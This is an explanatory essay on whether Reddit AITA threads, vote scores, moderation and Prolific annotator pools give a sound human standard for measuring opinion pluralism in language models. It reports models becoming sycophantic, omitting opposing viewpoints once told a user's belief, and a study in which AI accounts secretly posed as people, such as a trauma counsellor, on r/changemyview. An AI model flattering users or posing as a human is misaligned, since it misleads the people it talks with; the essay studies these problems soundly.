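A small share of the people who post in forum threads write much of the content. The dataset used in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2022) contains 364,000 verdicts on 21,000 AITA posts, written by 104,000 people. About 13,000 of them, or an eighth, gave more than five verdicts each, and together they wrote 210,000 verdicts, or 58 percent of the total. They averaged about 16 verdicts per person, compared with fewer than two for everyone else.

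The concentration of verdicts among frequent commenters would distort the overall result if they judged differently from occasional ones. As a rough check, frequent commenters chose "not the asshole" in 150,000 of their 210,000 verdicts, or 71 percent, compared with 104,000 of the remaining 154,000, or 68 percent. Weighting the two groups by their number of members instead of their number of verdicts would lower the overall share only from about 70 to 68 percent. Concentration therefore had little effect on the average verdict in this dataset, though it could still matter on particular topics or for the range of reasons that people give.

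Threads are also not independent samples. Plepi and colleagues linked each pair of frequent commenters who had written under the same post. This produced 1.3 million links, so each person had shared a post with about 200 others on average. An evaluator who collects a thousand AITA threads will encounter many of the same people repeatedly. Treating each thread as a fresh group of respondents would make the results look more certain than they are.

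Little is known about who these people are. Plepi and colleagues searched the frequent commenters' writing for phrases such as "I am a woman" and for Reddit shorthand such as "[32F]" for a 32-year-old woman. They identified 25 percent as female and 17 percent as male, and could not classify the other 58 percent. Only about 16 percent gave an age, and their median age was 28.

Among AITA commenters whose sex could be identified, 60 percent were women, whereas two thirds of Reddit's American news audience are men. Women may mention their sex more often, so this doesn't prove that most AITA commenters are female. But the difference is a good reason not to apply sitewide figures to a single forum. An evaluator who gave women's verdicts extra weight to correct for Reddit's male majority could make the AITA data less representative.

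### How PLURALEVAL builds a standard from threads

PLURALEVAL is the most developed attempt to use threads as a reference population. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* introduced this evaluation method in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. The method's dataset, WildSCOPE, contains about 1,200 threads from the Reddit forums AITA, AskPolitics and AskEconomics.

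The method first splits each comment into single opinions. An AITA comment such as "You should have told your sister sooner, but she had no right to shout at you" contains two opinions, and a model's answer might include only one of them. Next, an algorithm groups similar opinions from the whole thread and summarises each group as one viewpoint. These viewpoints are the human standard for that thread.

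The researchers then give the tested model the same question. A second language model, the matcher, checks whether the answer expresses each viewpoint on the list, which gives a coverage score. The method also measures precision, the share of opinions in the answer that appear in the thread, which is close to what Wu and Bodhwani call validity.

The team used this method to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. They asked models the same questions with and without a statement of what the user believed. When told the user's belief, the models covered fewer of the crowd's viewpoints, mainly because they left out opposing ones. They also got worse at judging which opinions were popular. GPT-4.1 had to pick the more popular of two viewpoints from an AITA thread, with popularity measured by votes. It chose correctly 77.4 percent of the time without a stated belief and 71.2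 percent with one. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the model lost nearly a quarter of its advantage over chance.

Both results depend on the automated steps. The team's replies to reviewers, published with *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, report two human checks. Annotators preferred the team's clusters to those of a leading alternative method 65.5 percent of the time. This shows that the clusters are better than the alternative, but they could still be wrong. If the algorithm splits one viewpoint into two, a model that omits that viewpoint loses twice as much coverage.

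In the other check, two people reviewed 100 of the matcher's decisions and agreed with 80 percent of them. In most of the disagreements, the matcher had accepted an opinion that was on the same topic but subtly different. The sample was balanced between matches and non-matches. If the matcher had accepted 50 pairs and rejected 50, and all 20 errors were wrongly accepted pairs, then 20 of the 50 accepted matches were wrong, and a measured coverage of 0.50 would mean a true coverage of about 0.30. This is close to the worst case, but it suggests that the absolute scores could be much too high.

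The researchers argue that the matcher's leniency does not distort comparisons between models because it affects all of them, but this holds only if the matcher is equally lenient towards each. An answer that touches vaguely on many topics gives the matcher more chances to accept a false match than a short, precise answer does.

Reviewers raised two other problems with the coverage scores. One reviewer pointed out that the team pooled several of the model's answers to the same question, whereas a user normally sees only one. A model could therefore score well by giving a different one-sided answer each time. Another reviewer asked for evidence that people would regard the higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. The team replied that this is hard to arrange, because a judge would have to know every viewpoint in the crowd to say whether an answer covered them. OvertonBench avoids this problem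 by asking each participant only whether an answer represents their own view, but unlike PLURALEVAL, it has to recruit and pay participants.

### The argument over Reddit's skew

A reviewer also objected to Reddit as a source, writing that its users are disproportionately male and ideologically skewed. The reviewer said that any dataset built from the site should state how this affects the results or justify the claim that it doesn't.

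The team agreed that Reddit "is not universally representative" but defended using it. Earlier projects on question answering, emotion detection and dialogue generation had used Reddit because it offers large amounts of natural discussion with votes attached, and other researchers can repeat the collection. The team promised to acknowledge the skew and interpret their results as specific to the platform. They added that PLURALEVAL would work with any other collection of opinions.

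The appeal to precedent is weak. Those earlier projects needed examples of how people ask questions, express emotions or hold conversations. A pluralism benchmark uses the comments as evidence of which opinions exist, so a missing group matters more. The promise to interpret results as platform-specific is a much better answer, but it narrows what a score means. High coverage shows that a model included what Reddit's commenters wrote, and those comments may leave out a view common among older Republicans.

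Reddit's skew matters less for the sycophancy result. The team measured each model against the same threads twice and changed only whether the user had stated a belief, so the skew is present in both measurements. An older or more conservative set of commenters might have produced a larger or smaller drop, but the skew is unlikely to explain why there is a drop.

The same reviewer complained that the method mostly records whether a viewpoint is present, and treats a view from a few comments much like one that dominates the thread. The researchers replied that their field now usually uses "Overton pluralism" in this sense. Their popularity tests use votes to measure prevalence, but only to rank viewpoints. They left estimating the exact share behind each viewpoint to future work. Even an exact count would give shares of a thread's comments or votes, and the evidence on who comments gives little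 reason to treat those as shares of the public.

### PERSPECTRA and range without prevalence

Another benchmark, *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026), leaves out how common each view is. It starts from Kialo, a debating site where users post short arguments for and against a claim, and combines it with Reddit. Kialo's arguments are neatly organised but terse, while Reddit's comments are closer to ordinary speech but messy and expensive to label.

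The researchers took 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo. For each topic, they found the 20 most relevant Reddit threads and collected up to 100 comments from each, starting with the highest-scoring. They used a similarity measure to pick the five comments closest in meaning to each opinion. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then rewrote the opinion five times, each time borrowing style and detail from one of the comments. This produced 3,810 passages of about 100 words each.

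Human raters checked 100 passages and gave them an average of 4.92 out of 5 for keeping to the original opinion and 4.42 for sounding natural. The Reddit comments scored lower, averaging 3.31 for relevance to the topic. The passages therefore express the opinions of Kialo users, with Reddit contributing mostly tone.

Because of this design, the dataset's frequencies don't show how common each opinion is among people. The dataset has 373 opinions in favour and 389 against, and every opinion appears in exactly five passages, however many people hold it. A developer who trained a model to reproduce these proportions would be teaching it that nearly every controversy is evenly split. Nie and colleagues instead use the data to test whether models can count the distinct opinions in a passage, match passages to opinions, and work out which side a mixed passage favours. Models tended to overcount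 the viewpoints and to misread writers who concede a point to the other side.

PERSPECTRA's list of opinions could serve as a standard for an Overton test. It has an advantage over a Reddit thread because an unpopular argument does not need many supporters to be included. But the list is still limited to what Kialo's users thought to write. Each topic has between 4 and 18 opinions, and nobody polled a population to find out which views were missing or which ones people consider reasonable.

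### Do AITA verdicts match other people's?

The best evidence on whether AITA resembles a wider public comes from Yudkin and colleagues. They analysed 369,161 AITA posts from April 2018 to July 2021 and 11 million comments that gave a verdict. They sorted the posts into 29 types of dilemma, such as breaking a promise, being rude or failing to do what a relative expects. When each comment was weighted by its upvotes, an average of 31 percent of the verdicts on a post blamed its writer.

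Their second study surveyed 510 Americans from an online panel, in a sample that matched the census on basic characteristics. Each participant described an experience that had made them worry they were in the wrong. Participants did not judge any dilemmas, so the study did not test AITA's verdicts against the public's. It mainly aimed to find out whether people outside Reddit face the same kinds of dilemma, and to a large extent they do. Across the 29 types, the correlation between how often each appeared on AITA and in the sample was 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. But the most common type on AITA was doing something that a partner, friend or relative disapproves of, while in the sample it was causing harm unintentionally.

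The researchers did compare verdicts in two other ways. A separate group of 144 participants read the 510 stories and rated how wrong each writer had been. They condemned broadly the same types of behaviour as AITA users did, with a correlation of 0.68. This analysis was exploratory and not registered in advance, and the two groups were judging different stories. It also compared averages for whole types of dilemma, so people could agree that lying is worse than rudeness and still disagree about most individual cases.

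An earlier stage of the project provided the more direct comparison, because both groups judged the same stories. The team recruited 1,227 online workers to classify 5,090 AITA posts and also asked them for their own verdicts. The two groups' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59.

| What was compared | Who took part outside Reddit | Correlation with AITA |
|---|---|---|
| How often each type of dilemma occurs | 510 Americans, matched to the census | 0.73 |
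| How harshly people judge each type, using different stories | 144 other participants | 0.68 |
| Verdicts on the same 5,090 posts | 1,227 online workers | 0.59 |

The evidence from Yudkin and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that AITA's evaluations generalise to the broader population. The team did not select the online workers to represent the public, and the workers' average age was about 34. A standard for distributional pluralism also has to get the overall level of blame right, which a correlation does not measure. If AITA blamed people 20 points less often than the public did on every post, the correlation would still be 1.

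However, the correlation of 0.59 probably understates the agreement between the two groups, because most posts had only three or four outside raters and chance had a large effect on each post's average. The result is good evidence that AITA's commenters and other internet users tend to blame the same people, but it doesn't show how often each group assigns blame.

In *SOCIALGAZE*, Vijjini, Menon and colleagues (2024) gave models 1,500 AITA posts and found that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, blamed the narrator in 51 percent of them, compared with 16 percent for the AITA community. GPT-3.5 was much harsher than the community, but this comparison can't show whether it was also harsher than the public.

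The 16 percent also reflects how the researchers chose the posts. They kept only those on which more than 70 percent of the judgements agreed, which removed the most divisive conflicts before testing. This is sensible for a test with one expected answer per post, but it makes the dataset a poor standard for pluralism, which matters mostly when people disagree. Vijjini and colleagues call the majority verdict a form of "human consensus" rather than the truth, but it is more precisely the consensus of AITA's participants on the cases they found easiest.

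### AI-written posts and bots

All of these comparisons assume that people wrote the comments, which is mostly safe for the older datasets. The AITA posts that Yudkin and colleagues used end in July 2021, and those in SOCIALGAZE end in October 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Reddit already had bots, but few could have written a convincing moral argument. An evaluator who wants current opinions has to use newer threads, where fluent writing is no longer evidence that a person wrote the comment.

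Undisclosed AI comments have appeared in debates on Reddit. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators learned about the experiment when the researchers told them.

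The usual filters would not have caught such accounts. When Nie and colleagues collected Reddit comments for PERSPECTRA, they removed those by moderators, by Reddit's automatic moderator and by any account with "bot" in its name. These filters remove programs that identify themselves, but not accounts that pose as people.

AI-written comments cause a particular problem when the evaluator is testing a language model, because they can make the model look more human than it is. Suppose a fraction *a* of the comments come from AI accounts whose opinions have the same distribution as the tested model's. If P is the distribution of human opinions and Q the model's, the evaluator is really comparing the model with a mixture of the two:

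TV((1 − a)P + aQ, Q) = (1 − a) × TV(P, Q)

If a fifth of a forum's comments come from AI accounts with the same opinions as the tested model, and the true distance between the model and the human commenters is 0.20, the measured distance will be 0.16. Real AI accounts will not match the model exactly, and someone running a campaign could make them express any opinion, so the measured distance could also be too large.

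AI accounts can also distort coverage scores. Suppose people in a thread express ten viewpoints and a model covers five, scoring 0.50. If AI accounts add two viewpoints that the model also tends to produce, it now covers seven of twelve and its score rises to 0.58, even though the added viewpoints may have no human supporters. Evaluators could check for this by scoring a model separately on threads from before and after ChatGPT's release. It would be a warning sign if the model seemed much closer to the newer threads, although people's opinions and the mix of topics will have changed too.

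Surveys can also collect machine-written answers. Yudkin and colleagues recruited 550 people for their second study and dropped 40, either because their answers were too short or because they had used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT answers were easy to spot because several contained identical stories about a birthday party. An evaluator who uses forum threads can't ask the participants to verify who they are, and can't recruit replacements for any who turn out to be machines.

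The effect of AI-written text also depends on where it appears in a thread. If an AI account posts a made-up conflict on AITA and people respond, their verdicts are still human opinions about a fictional case, much like answers to a hypothetical survey question. An evaluator can use them to study how people judge conflicts, but not which conflicts people have. AI-written replies do more harm because the evaluator counts them as opinions from the reference population.

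## How do votes and moderation change the opinions a forum shows?

A comment's vote score, its upvotes minus its downvotes, can reflect the opinions of forum members who vote but never comment. However, it is a poor substitute for counting how many members hold each view. PLURALEVAL uses votes to decide which of two viewpoints is more popular. The comments an evaluator collects also exclude any that moderators, authors or researchers have removed.

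### Why a vote score is not a headcount

A comment with four upvotes and no downvotes has a score of +4, and so does a comment with 52 upvotes and 48 downvotes, although its hundred voters are almost evenly split. Reddit once showed upvote and downvote totals separately, with deliberate inaccuracies to frustrate spammers. It removed these totals in July 2014, according to *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015).

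The score also depends on how many people saw the comment. If 1,000 people see a comment and 5 percent upvote it, it scores +50. If 50 people see another and 40 percent upvote it, it scores only +20, although a far larger share of its readers liked it. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports that Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments by default, while popular posts often drew thousands. The default order favoured comments with a high ratio of upvotes to downvotes, and it ranked each reply only against other replies to the same comment. A good reply to an unpopular comment could therefore stay out of sight. Most comments never received a vote, so a low score often means that few people voted and is weak evidence of what readers thought.

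Some votes are also fake. Reddit said in 2026 that it was revoking close to two million inauthentic votes a day, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*.

### Experiments with random votes

Early votes can influence later ones. This is hard to show by observation, because a comment that people like will attract upvotes both early and late. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, therefore ran an experiment on a social news site, randomly giving some comments an artificial upvote, giving others an artificial downvote, and leaving a control group alone. The upvote made the next viewer 32 percent more likely to upvote the comment, and raised final ratings by 25 percent on average. The downvote attracted some further downvotes, but more people upvoted the comment to correct it, as Aral told MIT News.

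In his own summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), Taylor reports little evidence that the artificial votes drew in a different set of voters. The same kinds of users gave a larger share of upvotes, so at least part of the effect was a change in how people judged the comment.

The effect also varied by subject. According to passages quoted in *Meta*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the team found herding on politics, business, and culture and society, but detected none on economics or general news. The site did not sort comments by popularity, so the artificial upvote did not move a comment up the page.

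Glenski and Weninger ran two experiments on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked a new post or comment and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing. They recorded the final scores of 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments four days later, leaving out their own votes.

| Experiment | Effect of one random upvote | Effect of one random downvote |
|---|---|---|
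| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | +25% | No lasting fall, because other users corrected it |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | +11% | −5% |
| Glenski and Weninger, comments | No significant rise in the average | −37% |

A downvote also cut a comment's chance of reaching a score of 2,000 by nearly half. Glenski and Weninger suggest that in a long thread, a single downvote can push a comment out of the 200 that readers see by default. They could not test this because they did not record each comment's position on the page. Artificial votes had less effect on comments if the program waited half an hour or an hour before voting, but the delay made little difference for posts.

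Both experiments were randomised, and both found that a single arbitrary vote could change the final score. They are more than a decade old, though, and Reddit's present ranking may produce effects of a different size. An evaluator can average out some of this noise if many comments express the same viewpoint, but not if only one or two do, or if early voters mostly favour one side.

### How sorting by score can erase a minority

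Suppose a thread has 200 comments, 120 (60 percent) for side A and 80 (40 percent) for side B. Among the people who vote, 70 percent favour A. Each voter upvotes comments on their own side and downvotes the rest, and each comment gets ten votes. An A comment then receives seven upvotes and three downvotes, for a score of +4, while a B comment receives the reverse, for a score of −4. Every A comment ranks above every B comment, so an evaluator who collects the top 50 comments will find no support for B.

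If *v* is the share of voters who favour A and each comment gets *n* votes, the average scores are:

Score of an A comment = n(2v − 1)

Score of a B comment = −n(2v − 1)

Whenever *v* is above one half, the average A comment outranks the average B comment. A 55 percent majority of voters produces the same order as a 90 percent majority if each comment gets enough votes to average out chance. In the original example, ten votes per comment are nearly enough. If ten randomly chosen voters judged each comment, the top 50 would include at least one B comment in only about one thread in five.

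The result does not depend on downvotes, which is important because Reddit discourages them and most votes are upvotes. If people upvoted their own side and never downvoted, A comments would average +7 and B comments +3, so the order would be the same. The result does depend on people voting by side, because voters who reward a funny or well-argued comment from their opponents would let some B comments into the top 50.

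### Three ways to turn a thread into a reference

An evaluator could take the top comment as the forum's answer, add up the votes behind each cluster of similar opinions, or count every individual verdict. The example gives very different results:

| Method | Share for A |
|---|---|
| Top comment | 100% |
| Top 50 comments | 100% |
| Total upvotes for each side | 78% |
| Average upvotes per comment on each side | 70% |
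| Every comment counted once | 60% |

A model that chose A 60 percent of the time would match the count of comments exactly. Its total variation distance would be 0.18 from the upvote totals and 0.40 from the top comment.

The 78 percent comes from adding up 840 upvotes for A and 240 for B. It describes neither the commenters, 60 percent of whom favour A, nor the voters, 70 percent of whom do, because the sum counts A's lead twice, once in the number of comments and again in the upvotes on each. The upvote-weighted share of blame that Yudkin and colleagues reported for AITA likewise mixes what commenters wrote with how readers voted. Averaging the upvotes per comment recovers the voters' split in the example, but only because every comment gets the same number of votes. An evaluator working with Reddit scores would also lack the separate upvote totals. Adding up the scores themselves gives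 +480 for A and −320 for B, which cannot be converted into shares.

Using only the top comment misrepresents a forum less when most people agree. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024) paired the top comment on AITA posts with a random other comment from the same thread. They say the two were often similar in perspective and style, and their classifier could barely tell them apart. On an evenly divided post, though, a random comment would disagree with the top one about half the time. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate how each comment would affect a reader's verdict, so their study is not evidence of how top comments influence people.

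Counting every comment once is the best of the three for distributional pluralism because it preserves minority opinions and describes an identifiable group, the people who commented. It still leaves out everyone who only voted or read.

### What counting individual verdicts found

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, counted individual verdicts. They collected 22,451 AITA posts from July to December 2024, with 684,360 direct replies. For each post, the human standard was the share of verdicts that the writer's behaviour was acceptable. They asked a model for its verdict as many times as there were human verdicts, then took the difference between the model's share and the human share, which here is the total variation distance.

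The results are based on a much smaller set of posts. To keep models from drawing on threads in their training data, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each dilemma without AITA's typical language. They then asked the same model three times whether the new version was from AITA, and kept only the 7.2 percent of posts that it never identified as coming from there. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 verdicts, or 32 per dilemma on average.

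The ten models, all now several generations old, had average distances from the commenters of 0.23 to 0.34. Pooling their answers reduced the distance to 0.22. The models matched the commenters well when at least 90 percent of commenters agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the distance was about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.30 for the pool, because models often repeated one verdict, usually "acceptable", while people were split.

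Chance explains part of this pattern. Two samples of 32 verdicts from the same evenly divided population would differ by about 10 points on average. If 95 percent of the population agreed, the samples would differ by about 4 points. Even a perfect model would therefore seem to do worse on divided dilemmas, but not by 30 points.

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models gave, using a list of 60 moral values. Both groups mostly favoured the same values, such as autonomy, care and respect, but the ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions and only 35.2 percent of the commenters'. Comparing only the top values on each list would have missed this difference.

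Giving the models the ages and genders of AITA users to imitate did not close the gap. Value profiles worked better. The team calculated how often commenters cited each value on a given topic, drew a set of values at random, weighted by those frequencies, and told the model to judge the dilemma by them. The average distance fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on low-consensus dilemmas.

The second of these results is less impressive than it looks, because a model that gave each verdict half the time would never be more than 10 points off when commenters split between 50–50 and 60–40. But random answers would do badly on dilemmas where nearly everyone agrees, so added randomness doesn't fully explain the overall improvement. Because the profiles came from AITA's own commenters, the experiment showed that a model can be moved towards their opinions, but not whether it also moved towards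 those of the wider public.

Some of the gap between models and commenters could also come from the rewriting of the dilemmas, because commenters judged the original posts while the models judged shorter, more abstract versions. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 AITA posts and found that retelling a dilemma from a different point of view, without the forum's language, changed 24.3 percent of verdicts. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail, changed 7.5 percent.

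### Do people change their verdicts when they see other people's?

Commenters can read earlier replies before they write, so even a count of individual verdicts may not measure independent opinions. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, tested how people respond to a summary of AITA's verdicts. They recruited 2,159 adults through Prolific and gave each two dilemmas from a set of 135. Participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating, saw information about AITA's commenters, and then answered again. The control group did an unrelated task instead of seeing that information.

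| What participants saw | Judgement weakened | Judgement strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people's verdicts | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How many commenters agreed and disagreed with them | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| How certain the commenters on each side were | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

A judgement counted as weakened if the participant changed their verdict or became less confident, and as strengthened if they kept the verdict and became more confident. The researchers calculated the strengthening rate only for people whose confidence could still rise. Among participants who saw only how the commenters had split, 27.3 percent of judgements weakened when the participant was in the minority, and 7.9 percent weakened when they were in the majority.

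If the same thing happens in threads, an early majority could grow partly because people who disagree lose confidence and keep quiet or switch sides. The experiment doesn't show how large this effect would be, because participants saw percentages instead of a page of arguments, and many of the weakened judgements involved only a drop in confidence.

A tally of verdicts also leaves out how certain the commenters were. When the minority made up less than about 30 percent of commenters, the majority usually sounded more certain. On more evenly divided posts, either side could sound more certain. Two threads with a 55–45 split could therefore differ in how firmly people hold their views, and a model could match both splits while expressing the wrong degree of confidence.

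Chen and colleagues chose to count comments and ignore votes. They explain that vote totals depend on when a researcher collects them, so nobody can reproduce the data later, and that votes tend to accumulate in favor of the majority or official verdict. The voting experiments support the second concern, although they also show that people sometimes correct an unfair downvote.

### What do moderators remove?

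Reddit has sitewide rules, but volunteer moderators write and enforce each community's own rules. Moderators removed more than 81 million posts and comments in the second half of 2025, according to Reddit's Transparency Report for that period. Automated tools handled 68.6 percent of these removals.

Moderators sometimes post an explanation when they remove something. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) covers 11.8 million such explanations from 2021 to 2025. The shares below leave out the roughly one in ten that do not appear under any of the listed reasons:

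| Reason for removal | Bots | Moderators' personal and team accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with the account | 62% | 18% |
| Formatting or structure | 20% | 16% |
| Breaking a community rule or off topic | 9% | 29% |
| Low quality | 6% | 17% |
| Spam or scams | 3% | 15% |
| Harmful or illegal content | 1% | 5% |

Most explained removals therefore had little to do with the opinion expressed, but they can still change the reference population. For example, a rule against new accounts would exclude newcomers whatever they think, and newcomers may think differently from regulars. An evaluator may also lose some opinions that people would give only anonymously. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) found that content from throwaway accounts, which people create for temporary use, was more likely to break rules and so more likely to be removed, although moderators did not treat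 these accounts more harshly than others.

Criticism of moderators is especially likely to disappear. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) trained classifiers to imitate the removal decisions of different communities, then tested them on 50 artificial comments that contained the word "mod" but did not criticise anyone. In 34 percent of the communities, the classifier would have removed more than 80 percent of these comments. Real moderators may be more lenient than the classifiers, but a thread about how a forum is run is a poor place to measure what members think of its moderators.

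Removing spam and abuse usually improves the reference. If someone added 50 copies of an advertisement for side A to the 200-comment example, A's share would rise from 60 to 68 percent even though A had gained no supporters. Deleting the copies would restore the correct figure. Removing abuse may also keep people in the conversation who would otherwise have been driven away.

Removing a post can also improve what its author writes later. The University of Florida describes a study of about 10,000 users in 40 communities, in which users whose posts moderators had removed went on to break fewer rules and receive more upvotes on their posts. The association was stronger when moderators explained the removal. More upvotes could mean that users learned to write better posts, or that they learned to say what the community likes, which would be a loss for a pluralism evaluation.

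### Do moderators remove opposing opinions?

There is good evidence that political bias affects some moderators' decisions. *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation* (Huang, Choi and Wan, 2024) used a dataset of 1.2 million users to estimate the political leanings of moderators and of users whose comments had been removed. Moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments whose politics differed from their own. People who lost a comment then wrote less about politics in the same community, so each removal may also reduce the number of later comments available to an evaluator.

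It is harder to say which opinions go missing across the whole site. In *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* (Godfrey, 2024), Huang says the bias is not limited to one side. *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits* (Çıtak, 2024) reports that the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62 on a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat). The averages are close, so the bias probably matters most inside individual communities. A conservative forum may lose liberal comments while a liberal one loses conservative comments, and pooling the two forums would not restore the missing comments.

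An experiment described by Nautilus supports the idea that political disagreement itself leads to comment removals. People who disagree with a community may also be ruder to it, and moderators could be reacting to their tone, but the experiment varied the offensiveness of comments separately from their politics. Participants who identified very strongly with a political cause removed almost 30 percent of the comments that opposed their views and about 16 percent of those they found more agreeable. These figures apply to the most committed participants, not to moderators in general.

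If moderators on side A removed comments at those rates in the 200-comment example, 16 percent of A comments and 30 percent of B comments, about 101 A comments and 56 B comments would remain. A's share would rise from 60 to roughly 64 percent, a much smaller change than from collecting only the top 50. Coverage could suffer more, because a view that appears in only one B comment would have a 30 percent chance of disappearing completely.

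Neutral moderation rules can also reduce the range of opinions a forum shows. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a forum whose users dislike content from the other political side. In the model, moderation that targets only toxic comments can still discourage the political minority from posting civil ones. An outside observer might blame biased moderators for the absence of users who censored themselves. The model doesn't estimate how often this happens.

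### Deleted comments and researchers' filters

Authors also delete their own comments, perhaps because they changed their minds, attracted downvotes or worried about being identified. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) explains that Reddit replaces a comment with "deleted" if its author withdrew it and with "removed" if moderators took it down. An evaluator who combines the two labels cannot distinguish moderators' decisions from authors' own.

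An evaluator can use these markers to calculate how much the missing comments could matter, even though the markers don't show what those comments said. Suppose the 200-comment thread also contains 20 markers. If all 20 missing comments supported A, A's share would be 140 out of 220, or 64 percent. If they all supported B, it would be 120 out of 220, or 55 percent. Reporting that range is more honest than treating 60 percent as exact, although the range doesn't account for people who decided not to comment.

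Researchers then filter the posts again, and can discard far more than moderators do. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva dropped deleted and removed posts, posts about the forum itself and posts under 1,000 characters, so their dataset reflects the moderators' decisions and also excludes people who describe a conflict briefly. Russo and colleagues used a recognition test to discard almost 93 percent of their posts. The remaining dilemmas may be unusual for the forum, since the most typical AITA stories were presumably the easiest to recognise.

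Chen and colleagues started with 102,998 posts, of which 9,998 had at least 50 verdicts. They excluded rare topics and potentially distressing ones such as death, race and sex, then chose 105 closely divided posts and 30 with more agreement. This selection suits an experiment on disagreement, but it favors divided posts, so the 135 dilemmas can't be used to estimate how often AITA's users disagree. SOCIALGAZE's filter favors agreement instead, because it removed the most divisive posts.

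The choice of which verdicts to count can change the standard. Besides blaming or clearing the writer, AITA users can reply that everyone was in the wrong or that nobody was. Russo and colleagues dropped both answers, whereas Chen and colleagues counted "everyone" as blaming the writer and "nobody" as clearing them. Suppose a post has 50 replies that clear the writer, 20 that blame the writer, 20 that blame everyone and 10 that blame nobody. The share of verdicts clearing the writer is 71 percent (50 of 70) under the first rule and 60 percent (60 of 100) under the second.

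## Whose judgements do annotator pools supply?

An evaluator who uses an annotator pool chooses the question, pays people to answer it and can ask them about themselves, while one who collects forum threads has to accept whatever people wrote. Much of the work given to annotators is rating model outputs. In a survey described in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 58 percent of researchers who use crowdsourcing had used it to evaluate model outputs, compared with 33 percent for opinion surveys. The most common platforms were Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), both marketplaces for small online tasks.

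### How do researchers recruit paid raters?

People sign themselves up to Prolific, which says it checks every member's identity. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports 101,954 active members in the United States, 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada. The American pool is about one in 2,600 adults.

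A researcher posts a task with a rate of pay, and eligible members take the places mostly on a first-come, first-served basis, which favours regulars. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 members in July 2026 without quotas, and people with fewer than 100 approved submissions were underrepresented compared with the active pool. They also obtained the records of 408 members who had completed 712,930 tasks in just over three years, an average of about 1,750 each. Those members had volunteered their records and may be busier than most, but many raters have far more practice at answering questions than the public does.

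Researchers can also screen people by their past work. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) accepted only workers with an approval rate above 98 percent. Many studies add attention checks, simple instructions that a careless reader would miss.

If a researcher selects a "representative sample", Prolific divides the places among subgroups. The standard American version combines five age brackets, two sexes and five ethnic groups, which makes 50 subgroups. A political version uses three party affiliations instead of ethnicity, which makes 30. Every subgroup gets one place, and Prolific distributes the rest by share of the population. Those shares come from the census, except for party affiliation, where the figures come from the data company Statista.

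The subgroups are broad. The oldest age bracket is 55 and over, so a 56-year-old who still works could fill the retired bus driver's place. If places remain empty after 48 hours, the researcher can drop the age limits on them. Prolific says the final sample usually meets at least 95 percent of the requirements, but it counts traits rather than people. In its example of a 96 percent accurate sample, 100 of the 1,000 participants miss at least one requirement.

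### Why a matched sample is not a random one

Even a perfectly filled quota leaves out everyone who never joined the platform. Take one subgroup, such as white women aged 55 and over. Let *r* be the share of them who belong to the platform, *m* the share of members who agree with a statement, and *n* the share of non-members who agree. The true share for the subgroup is *rm* + (1 − *r*)*n*, but a quota sample can at best recover *m*. The error is therefore:

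m − [rm + (1 − r)n] = (1 − r)(m − n)

About one adult in 2,600 is on the platform, so 1 − *r* is almost exactly 1 and the error is nearly the whole difference between members and non-members. If 60 percent of members and 50 percent of non-members agree, the sample will be off by 10 points, and recruiting more members will not reduce this error. Random selection avoids it because non-members can also be chosen, although many of them will refuse.

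One comparison suggests that members do think differently on at least some subjects. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* reports the same survey about AI, given in late 2024 to 1,510 Americans in a representative Prolific sample and 1,099 from commercial panels run by Ipsos and other companies. The Prolific sample matched the census closely on age and sex, but it differed from the other sample in ways that the quotas did not cover:

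| | Prolific | Ipsos and other panels |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | 36% | 22% |
| Had talked with a robot or AI | 64% | 29% |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 57% | 66% |

Even after the researchers weighted both samples to the census, answers to 82 percent of the questions differed significantly. In samples of this size, a gap of about 4 percentage points is statistically significant on an evenly split question, so many of the differences may be small. The commercial panels used quotas rather than random selection, so we can't tell from the survey which sample was closer to the population's actual views. But the demographic traits and experience of AI that the researchers measured explained little of the gap, as one would expect if people who join Prolific differ from others of the same age, sex and background.

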